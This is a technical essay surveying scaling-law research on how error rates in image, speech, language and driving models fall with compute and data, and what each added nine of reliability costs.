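A regression across published models can't isolate the effect of compute. If larger networks tend to be newer and use better training methods, the fitted line is too steep because it includes gains that came from the methods. If many of the small networks come from teams who worked hard on efficiency, the line is too shallow. Both biases probably affect the ImageNet sample, where computation per pass explains only 43% of the variation. Some of the computation figures are also estimates based on network size.

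Dataset size also distorts these measurements. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) models error as a function of both network size and dataset size, because error follows a power law in either one only over a limited range when the other is fixed. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the network ViT-L/16 could not get below 27% error on 30 million training images, however long it trained, but it reached 19% with larger datasets. Its compute per pass was the same in both cases, so a chart of error against compute per pass would show both results at the same compute value.

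The remedy is to train one family of models at many sizes, give each enough data, and take the best result for each amount of the resource.

### Error against data

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu measured how error scales with the amount of training data. Their work came before most research on language-model scaling. They split each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size and searched for the best network for each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

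"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" reports that error fell as a power law in the amount of training data in every field tested. The exponent was 0.309 for ImageNet, 0.299 for the share of characters a speech recogniser gets wrong, and 0.128 for the share of word fragments a translation model gets wrong. Each additional nine, a tenfold cut in error, therefore takes about 1,700 times the images, 2,200 times the audio or 65 million times the translated text. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1.

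The exponent also depends on what counts as a failure. The ImageNet figure of 0.309 is for top-1 error, where the model's first guess has to be right. For the same models and images, the exponent was 0.488 for top-5 error, where any of five guesses may be right. At that exponent, each additional nine takes only about 110 times the data. Error therefore falls much faster with more data for a developer who can offer users a short list of answers than for one who has to give a single answer.

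These are multiples of data, and compute grows faster than data because the best network also gets larger. Hestness and colleagues found that the size of the best ImageNet network grew as the 0.573 power of the number of images. If compute is proportional to network size times data, the exponent for compute is 0.309/1.573, or about 0.20, and each additional nine takes roughly 120,000 times the compute. This estimate is rough because compute in image networks isn't exactly proportional to parameter count.

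They also found that better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two quite different speech models had the same exponent, as did two kinds of language model. Later results suggest that this isn't a general rule. Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to read handwritten digits, showing them each example once, and found that the exponent rose with the number of layers (*Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*). *Model Steering* (2025) reports a steeper line of ImageNet error against compute when an existing model guides the training of a new one. That comparison used only three network sizes and four lengths of training, which is little data for estimating an exponent. A real change in steepness would help far more than a lower curve, because it would reduce the compute needed for every later nine.

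### Error against compute in one family

Zhai and colleagues varied network size, training time and the amount of data together, using up to 3 billion images. They retrained whole networks on ImageNet and also ran a test that needed less compute, in which they froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to its output using ten labelled ImageNet images per category. Their published results are detailed enough to calculate how the exponent changes along the curve.

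| Training compute (FLOP) | Lowest error in the ten-image test | Exponent since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 7×10^18 | 48.7% | |
| 6×10^19 | 33.4% | 0.18 |
| 6×10^20 | 23.0% | 0.16 |
| 8×10^21 | 16.7% | 0.12 |
| 6×10^22 | 15.1% | 0.05 |

Over the first three orders of magnitude, the average exponent is 0.15, so each additional nine takes about 4 million times the compute. Over the last step it is 0.05, or 10^20 times the compute per nine. The researchers added a constant to their power law to describe this flattening, and concluded that even an infinitely large model would make errors. Some of those errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. But the last row comes from a single training run of the largest network, and that run may not have made the best use of its compute, which could also explain the flattening.

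The forecast for 5% error depends heavily on the exponent. Starting from 11.5% error, reaching 5% would take about 260 times the compute with an exponent of 0.15, and more than 10 million times with an exponent of 0.05. The projected 10^5-fold increase lies between the two. The controlled data therefore don't refute Thompson and colleagues, even though their method was weak. The data suggest that the regression was too pessimistic about the middle of the curve and may be too optimistic about its end.

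Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, which compared two designs that learn from captioned images, CLIP and MaMMUT. They trained up to 15 network configurations on as many as 3 billion examples and tested them on ImageNet without showing them any of its training images. They fitted a power law with a floor and checked it against the largest runs, which they had left out of the fit.

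The curve predicted 79.6% accuracy for a CLIP model beyond the range of the fit, and the measured value was 79.2%. For MaMMUT it predicted 82.0%, but the model reached 80.3%, which is below the 95% interval. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated data, since the run went through its 1.4 billion examples about nine times and the prediction assumed fresh ones. A curve that is accurate for fresh data can therefore overestimate accuracy when a developer runs out of data and has to repeat examples.

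At about 2×10^21 FLOP, where error is near 20%, their predictions for neighbouring budgets imply an exponent of about 0.1 on total error for both designs. This is close to the exponent on the corresponding part of Zhai and colleagues' curve, and to the old regression's 0.11. The match with the regression is partly coincidental, because the regression used computation per pass rather than training compute.

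On another task, labelling every pixel of an image, Nezhurina and colleagues report exponents of 0.208 and 0.354 for the two designs. These exponents describe only the excess error above a fitted floor, so although they look much better, they can't be compared directly with exponents for total error.

### Failures in simulated driving

Researchers lose interest in image benchmarks at error rates that would be unacceptable in a car. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied models at the driverless-taxi company Waymo that plan a car's path and predict how nearby road users will move. They trained 84 models of up to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving.

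They then put a series of these models in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths and the software selected one for the car to follow. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress along its route than the human driver had.

The number of driving failures fell as training compute grew, and a power law plus a constant described the trend. This is encouraging because earlier studies had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. But Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their compute range, a little over two orders of magnitude, is too narrow to establish a power law for these failures.

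The result is also limited because the failure rate counts collisions and excessive caution equally, and the two may fall at different rates. The team chose unusual and varied test scenarios, so the failure rate doesn't translate into failures per mile. They suspect that the constant comes largely from their limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simplified description of each scene. If so, more compute alone would not remove those failures, but better data might.

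### Exponents compared

None of the ImageNet curves above spans a full nine. A drop from 48.7% to 15.1% error is about half of one, so every ImageNet multiple in the table is an extrapolation beyond the measured data. Meir and colleagues found a power law heading towards zero error on handwritten digits, a much easier task. The ImageNet exponents for Zhai and colleagues and for Nezhurina and colleagues are calculated from their published results.

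| Study | Task and measure | Resource | Exponent | Multiple per nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet, top-1 error | Computation per pass | 0.11 | 10^9 |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet, top-1 error | Hardware burden | 0.07 | 10^14 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Question answering, graded score | Hardware burden | 0.13 | 50 million |
| Thompson and colleagues | Object detection, name tagging and translation, graded scores | Hardware burden | 0.02 | about 10^50 |
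| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet, top-1 error | Training images | 0.309 | 1,700 |
| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet, top-5 error | Training images | 0.488 | 110 |
| Hestness and colleagues | Speech, character error | Hours of audio | 0.299 | 2,200 |
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation, error per word fragment | Translated text | 0.128 | 65 million |
| Zhai and colleagues | ImageNet, ten-image test, 49% to 17% error | Training compute | 0.15 | 4 million |
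| Zhai and colleagues | ImageNet, ten-image test, 17% to 15% error | Training compute | 0.05 | 10^20 |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | ImageNet without its training images, near 20% error | Training compute | about 0.1 | about 10^10 |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | Pixel labelling, excess error only | Training compute | 0.208 and 0.354 | 64,000 and 670 |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Simulated driving, failed scenarios | Training compute | not established | not established |

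## Why error falls as a power law, and when it falls faster

Theorists have proposed several mechanisms that would make error fall as a power law, but they disagree about what sets the exponent. It could depend on how many dimensions the data have, how often rare cases occur or how wide the network is. The answer matters for reliability because a developer who knows it may be able to raise the exponent.

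### Covering a surface with pieces

A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, but recognisable photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a surface with only d dimensions, then uses its parameters to cut that surface into pieces and fit a simple function to each one.

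Take a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and cut it into small cubes with sides of length s. The number of pieces is

N = s^(−d), and therefore s = N^(−1/d)

If the true function is smooth and the network fits a flat patch to each piece, the gap between the two is about s², because a smooth curve departs from a straight line with the square of the distance. The excess loss grows with the square of this gap, so

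excess loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

With 40 dimensions, the exponent is 0.1. Halving the side of every piece takes about a trillion (2^40) times as many pieces and lowers the excess loss 16-fold. In d dimensions, cutting the excess loss tenfold takes 10^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 100 times as many for 8 dimensions and ten billion times as many for 40.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' final layers, and their estimates closely matched the values implied by the exponent. The formula also worked for a simple network that classified small photographs, and that network's error rate fell with about the same exponent as its loss.

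The theory did not predict the exponent for language. The 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 had at least 90 measured dimensions, which implies an exponent of about 0.044 for parameters instead of the observed 0.076. The method used to count dimensions is also unreliable above about 20. The result doesn't refute the theory, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, and a function with a simple structure can be much easier to fit. This also undermines the inference by Succi and colleagues that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. Their stronger point is that the derivation assumes smooth data, and that rough data would lower 4/d.

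A problem has simple structure if, for example, it separates into independent parts. Only the part with the most dimensions then limits the exponent, as Sharma and Kaplan confirmed by training networks on sums of smaller functions. If a nine-dimensional problem consists of three separate three-dimensional ones, cutting excess loss tenfold takes about 6 times as many parameters instead of about 180 times as many.

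### The long tail of rare cases

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that only memorises. It stores every labelled example, answers correctly when the same case comes up again, and fails on any case it has not met. If case k occurs with probability p_k, then after D random examples its expected error rate is

E = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

This is the probability that the next case is new to the learner. It depends on how much of the total probability lies in rare cases.

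Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which frequency falls as a power of rank. Suppose that p_k is proportional to k^(−(1+t)), where a small t means a heavy tail, with much of the probability in rare cases. If the learner knows the n most common cases and nothing else, its error rate is proportional to the sum over the rest:

Σ (k > n) k^(−(1+t)) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(1+t)) dk = n^(−t)/t

After D examples it has probably met every case with a frequency above about 1/D. The number of such cases, n, is proportional to D^(1/(1+t)), so

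E ∝ D^(−t/(1+t))

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues applied the same sum to neural networks. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, and that training acquires the most often useful ones first. If each takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent is t for parameters and t/(1+t) for data.

If we also assume that a model fails a task exactly when it lacks the one skill the task needs, each additional nine requires multiplying parameters, data and compute by the factors in the table. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so its factor is the product of the other two.

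| Tail exponent t | Skills, and parameters, per nine | Data per nine | Compute per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 32 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^21 |

Each additional nine multiplies the data needed by more than it multiplies the skills needed, because each new skill is rarer than the last. When t is 1, the model must learn ten times as many skills to gain one more nine, and the rarest of them comes up a hundredth as often as the rarest skill needed for the previous nine.

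Hestness and colleagues' image experiments allow a rough check. Error fell as the number of training images grew, with an exponent of 0.309, which corresponds to a t of 0.45. The size of the best network should then grow as the 0.69 power of the number of images. They measured 0.573, which is fairly close for a model of pure memorisation.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In Pythia, a family of open language models, predictions of a few tokens improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on many skills at once, though they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

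They also tried to measure the tail directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. The group sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, while the models' loss exponent implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

The exponents for language loss are a bigger problem for the theory, which requires the data exponent, t/(1+t), to be smaller than the parameter exponent, t. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, and Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data gives 0.366 and 0.348. One likely reason is that larger networks learn more from each example, whereas the theory treats parameters and data as separate limits.

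### Power laws without a long tail

A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. To fit them in, it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. In an artificial network that Liu and colleagues built, the exponent depended on how much overlap they allowed. With little overlap, the network represented the most common features cleanly and left out the rest, so its loss was the long-tail sum. With a lot of overlap, it represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them.

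The amount of interference follows from geometry. Take two random directions in a space with m dimensions, each represented by an arrow of length 1, and turn the axes so that one arrow lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the other arrow. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry the average squared overlap is

1/m

Excess loss therefore falls in inverse proportion to the network's width. Liu and colleagues fitted four families of open language models and found a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 from the Chinchilla fit.

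If parameters grow as the 2.5th power of width, as they do in the Chinchilla models, a tenfold cut in excess loss takes ten times the width and a little over 300 times the parameters. Unless feature frequencies fall very steeply with rank, widening the network reduces interference for common and rare features alike, so the last failures needn't be the rarest cases.

The match in exponents is only indirect evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, notes that Liu and colleagues examined overlaps in the output layer, which doesn't identify what drives loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues expect width to matter less above about 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead.

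In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) removed the long tail from the data. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 lines and trained small Transformers to predict the next point on a random walk. Neither the points nor the steps between them had power-law frequencies, yet the loss fell as a power law towards a floor, with exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best-fitting exponential curves had squared errors about 7 and 24 times as large as those of the power-law fits.

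The power law arises partly because the model is estimating probabilities. If the model only counted how often each step occurs, its excess loss would fall as 1/D, because the squared error of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Loss can therefore follow a power law even when no rare cases remain to be discovered.

The tail may matter more for tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) compared artificial datasets with and without Zipf-like frequencies. In classification, these frequencies changed an S-shaped learning curve into a power law. In next-token prediction, the curve was a power law either way, and the frequencies did not affect how fast it eventually fell.

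For real text, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent without fitting anything to the loss curve. They start from the fact that the link between two words weakens with distance. If its strength at a distance of n tokens falls as n^(−b), and the sampling noise in a dataset of D tokens is about D^(−1/2), then a model can detect links up to a distance

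n = D^(1/(2b))

More data therefore let the model use words further back. If the uncertainty that remains after reading n tokens falls towards its limit as n^(−c), then

excess loss ∝ D^(−c/(2b))

They measured b and c in two collections of text and predicted exponents of 0.185 for simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both were consistent with the loss of models trained on the same text. At these exponents, cutting excess loss tenfold would take about 250,000 times as much data for the stories and 12 million times as much for Wikipedia. But these models could only use links between tokens up to a few tens of tokens apart, so the theory remains untested at the scale of commercial models.

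No single theory accounts for all the measured exponents. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives them another way, from correlations within a task's output, and notes that researchers consider predicting exponents in advance a central open problem.

### When each nine takes a fixed number of examples

Hutter's memorising learner can also improve much faster. If there are only M possible cases and all are equally common, its error rate is

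E = (1 − 1/M)^D ≈ e^(−D/M)

Each additional nine takes 2.3·M more examples, however many nines the learner already has. With 1,000 cases, that is 2,300 examples per nine.

Even under a power law, the error from each individual case shrinks exponentially. The power law appears when one adds up many cases with different rates. If the rates r follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like curve with a long right tail, averaging the exponentials gives

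average of e^(−rD) = (1 + D/h)^(−g)

where g and h describe the distribution's shape and spread. For large D this is a power law with exponent g. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) traces the same mathematics to older studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. Progress is exponential when each step removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty, and it follows a power law when the work consists of getting through a heavy tail of rare situations.

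If a task has a finite number of cases, its error must eventually fall faster than a power law. Once the learner has seen nearly all the cases, most of the remaining error comes from the rarest one, and the error then falls exponentially. A model that fills in a fixed set of forms might reach this stage, but one that answers arbitrary questions from the public probably won't.

When there are infinitely many distinct cases, a learner trained on random examples cannot do nearly as well. Hutter showed that even if the cases' frequencies fall exponentially with rank, error falls only as 1/D, where D is the number of training examples, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten times the data. Error doesn't reliably fall faster when the frequencies drop off more steeply than that.

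*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet et al., 2020) proves a more general result for problems where at least one of the rules available to the learner labels every example correctly. For any set of rules, the best guaranteed error falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/D, or arbitrarily slowly. The guarantee holds for every distribution of examples, although the constants may differ between distributions. Hutter's learner belongs to the slow group because a heavy enough tail can push its exponent arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem does not cover noisy labels, and it doesn't establish which group everyday language tasks belong to.

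Error can also fall exponentially while loss follows a power law. Hutter notes that with finitely many possible rules, losses that behave like a squared error typically fall as 1/D while the error rate falls exponentially. An answer is correct once the right option has the highest probability, even if the model's estimate of that probability is imprecise.

Measurements have not settled how common such cases are. The 2021 review *The Shape of Learning Curves* reports that large neural networks often seem to follow power laws, but that exponential curves remain possible for some simpler problems and methods.

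### Choosing the examples

Random data become less useful as a model improves. A memorising learner with an error rate of 0.001 already gets 999 of every 1,000 random examples right, so it can learn from only one of them. Each additional nine of reliability cuts the share of useful examples by a factor of ten.

A developer who could pick only new cases, in order of frequency, would avoid this waste. After D examples the learner would know the D most common cases, and the long-tail sum gives

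E ∝ D^(−t) instead of D^(−t/(1+t))

Selection raises the exponent. The factor by which data must grow for each additional nine becomes ten times smaller, for any t. When t is 1, the factor falls from 100 to 10. When t is 0.1, it falls from 10^11 to 10^10, which is still impractical, because even perfect selection only removes repeated examples and doesn't reduce the number of rare cases the model must learn.

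The gain from selection is much larger when the tail is thin. If each case is half as common as the one before, a developer who selects perfectly needs only 3.3 new cases for each additional nine, while random sampling still needs about ten times the data. With perfect selection, error therefore falls exponentially with the amount of data rather than as a power law. According to the review of earlier work in Cagnetta and colleagues' study of text statistics, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) achieved better than power-law scaling by curating data, both in theory and in experiments.

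Collecting failures from a product in use works on the same principle, because every logged failure is a case the model has not learned to handle. This saves training data and compute, but someone still has to encounter the failures. When t is 1, each additional nine requires fixing ten times as many faults, and finding them takes about a hundred times as much use. Simulating rare situations can shorten the search if engineers can guess what those situations are.

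If every fault takes equal effort to fix, Karpathy's remark that every nine is the same amount of work can be true only if each fault, ranked from most to least frequent, is rarer than the previous one by a constant factor. If fault frequencies have a Zipf-like tail, each nine requires fixing more faults than the last.

Both calculations may be too pessimistic, because a real model generalises and one example may fix many related failures. But a developer rarely knows in advance which examples are new to the model.

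### Prefactor and exponent

In the power law E = A·C^(−α), where E is error and C is compute, an improvement can lower the prefactor A or raise the exponent α. Halving A adds 0.3 of a nine at every level of compute, but each further nine still requires multiplying compute by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.1, that factor is 10^10. Raising the exponent to 0.15 reduces it to about 4.6 million for every nine.

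If Ord is right that better algorithms leave the exponent unchanged, they can only lower A. Several comparisons between designs support him. Sharma and Kaplan point out that the losses of Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language network, differ by a nearly constant factor over a wide range of model sizes. The two speech models that Hestness and colleagues compared also shared an exponent. Most of the theories would explain this, because they derive the exponent largely from the data, which a new design leaves unchanged.

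But this holds only among designs that learn in similar ways. In their work on text statistics, Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks share an exponent for a given dataset and differ in their prefactors. They expect much lower exponents from shallow networks, which can't efficiently learn even simple artificial grammars. They also mention an artificial language that convolutional networks, common in image recognition, learn better than Transformers do. A design with a higher exponent for real text may therefore exist.

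The move from Kaplan and colleagues' training recipe to Chinchilla's is a clearer counterexample. In Epoch AI's fit, the loss from limited data falls as D^(−0.366), where D is the amount of training data. The older recipe added so little data as compute C grew that this loss fell only as C^(−0.093). That is slower than the loss from limited model size, so the data term eventually dominates, and cutting it tenfold takes about 50 billion times the compute. Chinchilla's recipe grows model size and data together, which raises the compute exponent to 0.178 and reduces the multiple to 410,000. The change nearly doubled the exponent without a new kind of network or data, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

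Ord's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. But developers can't repeat the Chinchilla correction, because it removed an imbalance between model size and data. Once they have the best balance, the compute exponent can rise further only if the parameter exponent or the data exponent rises.

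## Whether task error follows loss

Models with lower loss usually fail fewer tasks, and researchers can often forecast a larger model's error rate from smaller models. But almost all of their measurements cover success rates below 90%, so estimates of the compute needed for later nines of reliability depend on how researchers extrapolate the fitted curve. Two curves that nearly match over the measured range can give estimates that differ several hundredfold.

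### From compute to loss to error

A developer can estimate a planned model's error rate in two steps. First, they extend the power law for loss from small models to the planned compute, which gives a predicted loss. Then they plot the small models' error rates against their losses, fit a curve called the link function, and read off the error rate at the predicted loss.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this procedure on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on three web datasets (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) and measured every model's loss on text from C4. For task error they averaged 17 tests of common sense, reading comprehension and symbol handling. They picked these from a set of 46 because at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points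 above chance on each. The average error rate fell with loss L as

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss. It is about 0.86 rather than 1, since guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. The constants k and γ set how quickly error drops as loss falls. For models trained on RedPajama, k is 2.21 and γ is 0.715.

The team fitted the link function to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They used it to forecast the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute as the six together. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value on RedPajama, 0.14% on C4 and 2.94% on RefinedWeb. In the fits, these models had an average error between 40% and 50%, so even the worst forecast missed by about 1.4 percentage points.

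Error rates on single tests were much harder to forecast than the average. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage, the forecast was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. On a set of easy school science questions, it was off by 5% to 29%. Averaging hides these misses because forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low. The forecast of the average also depended on which models were included in the fit. When the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the RedPajama fit, the miss grew from 0.05% to 10.64%. The method is therefore less useful to a developer who needs a reliable system for one particular job than the headline figure suggests.

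Developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Gadre and colleagues found that this raises excess loss at a given amount of compute but leaves the scaling exponent about the same, so cutting excess loss by a given factor still takes about the same multiple of compute.

### Where error levels off

The two steps together determine how error behaves at very large compute. Call the link function f(L) and the loss floor L₀. Close to the floor, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line:

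f(L) ≈ f(L₀) + f′(L₀)·(L − L₀)

where f′(L₀) is the slope of the link function at the floor. Excess loss, L − L₀, follows a power law B·C^(−α) in compute C, and therefore

error ≈ f(L₀) + f′(L₀)·B·C^(−α)

The first term is an error floor that more compute doesn't lower. The second term is the excess error, which falls with the same exponent as the excess loss.

If f(L₀) is zero, error falls to zero as a pure power law with the same exponent as the loss. The two fits to the Chinchilla data have exponents of 0.155 and 0.178, so each additional nine would then take 2.9 million or 410,000 times as much compute, respectively. If f(L₀) is above zero, the number of nines cannot exceed −log10 f(L₀).

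The fitted constants that Gadre and colleagues published imply a floor for the average error on their 17 tests of 19% for models trained on C4, 21% for RefinedWeb and 26% for RedPajama. The average would not reach even the first nine with any of the three datasets. The average error also falls slowly toward the floor. On the RedPajama fit, reducing it from 48%, the largest model's level, to 28.5% would take about 90 million times that model's compute.

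The three cases used the same tests and differed only in their training text, so these floors depend on the training recipe and should not be read as limits of language models in general. They also depend on the fitted loss floor, the least certain number in the calculation. On RedPajama, lowering the loss floor by 0.1 lowers the error floor by about 4 percentage points. That uncertainty is modest relative to a floor of 26%, but it is larger than the 1% error of a model with two nines. An average over 17 tests can also have a floor of 20% even if some of the tests have none.

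Well above the floor, error can fall much faster than loss. Take an invented task whose link function is S-shaped, with

error = 1/(1 + e^(10·(0.4 − x)))

where x is the excess loss. At an excess loss of 0.4, the model fails half the time. With a loss exponent of 0.178, each halving of the excess takes 49 times as much compute.

| Compute | Excess loss | Error rate | Nines | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
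| 1 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.3 | 48.2% |
| 49 | 0.2 | 11.9% | 0.9 | 10.1% |
| 2,400 | 0.1 | 4.7% | 1.3 | 2.9% |
| 118,000 | 0.05 | 2.9% | 1.5 | 1.1% |
| 5.8 million | 0.025 | 2.3% | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.8% | 1.7 | 0 |

The first halving of excess loss cuts the error rate more than fourfold, which a developer could easily mistake for a steep power law. The next halving cuts it by a factor of 2.5, and the last one shown cuts it by only a fifth. The excess error, in the final column, falls almost fivefold in the first step but only a little more than twofold in the last, approaching the factor of 2 by which excess loss falls. A fit to only the first two or three rows would miss the floor.

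This result would not hold in two cases. First, the link function may have zero slope at the loss floor. If error is proportional to the square of the excess loss, for example, its exponent is twice the loss exponent, and the compute multiple per nine drops from 410,000 to about 640. Second, error may reach zero before excess loss does, because the right answer only has to be the most probable one. Both cases are plausible for a narrow task with clear answers, but link functions haven't been measured at low enough loss to tell whether either occurs.

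### Fitting success rates directly to compute

Some researchers skip the loss step and fit success against compute. The formula they tend to use can be motivated by a simple case. Suppose that a model must produce ℓ tokens exactly. Its success rate Q is the product of the probabilities it gives to those tokens, so if L is its average loss on them,

−ln Q = ℓ·L

If L follows a power law with a floor, so does −ln Q:

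−ln Q = E₀ + K·C^(−α)

The constant E₀ caps the success rate, Q, at e^(−E₀). When Q is close to 1, −ln Q nearly equals the error rate (at 10% error it is 0.105), so if E₀ is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary power law for the error rate. In 2023, OpenAI used a version of the formula to forecast GPT-4's results on coding problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted the formula to Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used eight training checkpoints for each size, excluding a few abnormal ones, so compute spanned about five orders of magnitude. Each model wrote out solutions to 128 school-level problems from the GSM8K dataset and 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

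For a single attempt at a GSM8K problem, the exponent was between 0.12 and 0.15. That is close to the exponents for excess loss, as the simple case would lead one to expect. E₀ was about 2, which means that a model built this way would solve no more than 14% of the problems however much compute went into it. (The cap disappears when a model gets about a hundred attempts per problem and only one has to succeed.)

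The 14% cap is a weak finding. When the same team fitted the same results to parameters and tokens separately, they got an E₀ of 3.87, which implies a cap of 2%. A later open model from the Delphi family, with 25 billion parameters, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The test conditions differed, but the score suggests that the cap comes from Pythia and its training text rather than from school mathematics itself.

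Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how far ahead the formula can forecast. They left out the largest model, fitted the formula to the rest, and refitted it as they gradually removed the models that used the most compute. Single-attempt forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, −ln Q was off by around 10%, which for a model that solves 5% of problems is an error of about a third in the success rate. A third version of the formula replaced compute with the probability a model assigns to a worked solution. Its constants stayed stable when it was fitted to models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target, though its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other versions.

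Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped E₀ altogether. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks that cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They then fitted

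−ln Q = A·C^(−α)

to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The smallest misses, about half a point, came on SciQ, a set of science questions, and the largest, 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct formula with two-step forecasts on the same models. In this comparison, the two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points, and the direct formula missed by 1.5. The researchers attribute the gap to errors that compound from one step to the next. That is plausible, but on average the two-step curves already fitted the smaller models somewhat worse, so part of the gap may come from the choice of link function.

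For reliability, the missing E₀ matters more than the accuracy of the forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues assume that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, though they acknowledge that mislabelled questions can prevent this and offer a variant with a ceiling. Their data don't show which version is right. They also fitted a more flexible curve that doesn't force accuracy towards 100%, and each curve gave the better forecast on six of the twelve benchmarks. Dividing their absolute errors by their relative errors shows roughly how accurate the held-out models were. These models passed 90% only on SciQ, at about 93%, and ranged from 12% to 81% on the other benchmarks.

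### The tail of an S-shaped curve

Success rates plotted against the logarithm of compute often look like a stretched S. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted such curves to thousands of published and new benchmark results, to estimate the best score a developer can expect from a given training budget. The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic, which is easiest to write in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

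(1 − E)/E = (C/C₅₀)^b

C₅₀ is the compute at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is the slope of the log odds against the natural logarithm of compute. Solving for the error rate gives

E = 1/(1 + (C/C₅₀)^b) ≈ (C/C₅₀)^(−b)

The approximation holds when C is much larger than C₅₀, so the upper tail of a logistic curve in log compute is a power law with exponent b.

The compute needed for each additional nine of reliability can be calculated from the odds of success, which are 9 at a 90% success rate, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, which takes 11^(1/b) times the compute, where b is the exponent in the power law relating odds to compute. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by 10.09, which takes 10.09^(1/b) times the compute.

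| Slope b | 50% to 90% | 90% to 99% | 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6,561 | 14,641 | about 10,400 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 121 | 102 |
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 10.1 |

With a slope of 0.5, going from 90% to 99% reliability multiplies the required compute by 121, and going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by about 102. For later nines, the multiple approaches 100, the value for a pure power law with an exponent of 0.5.

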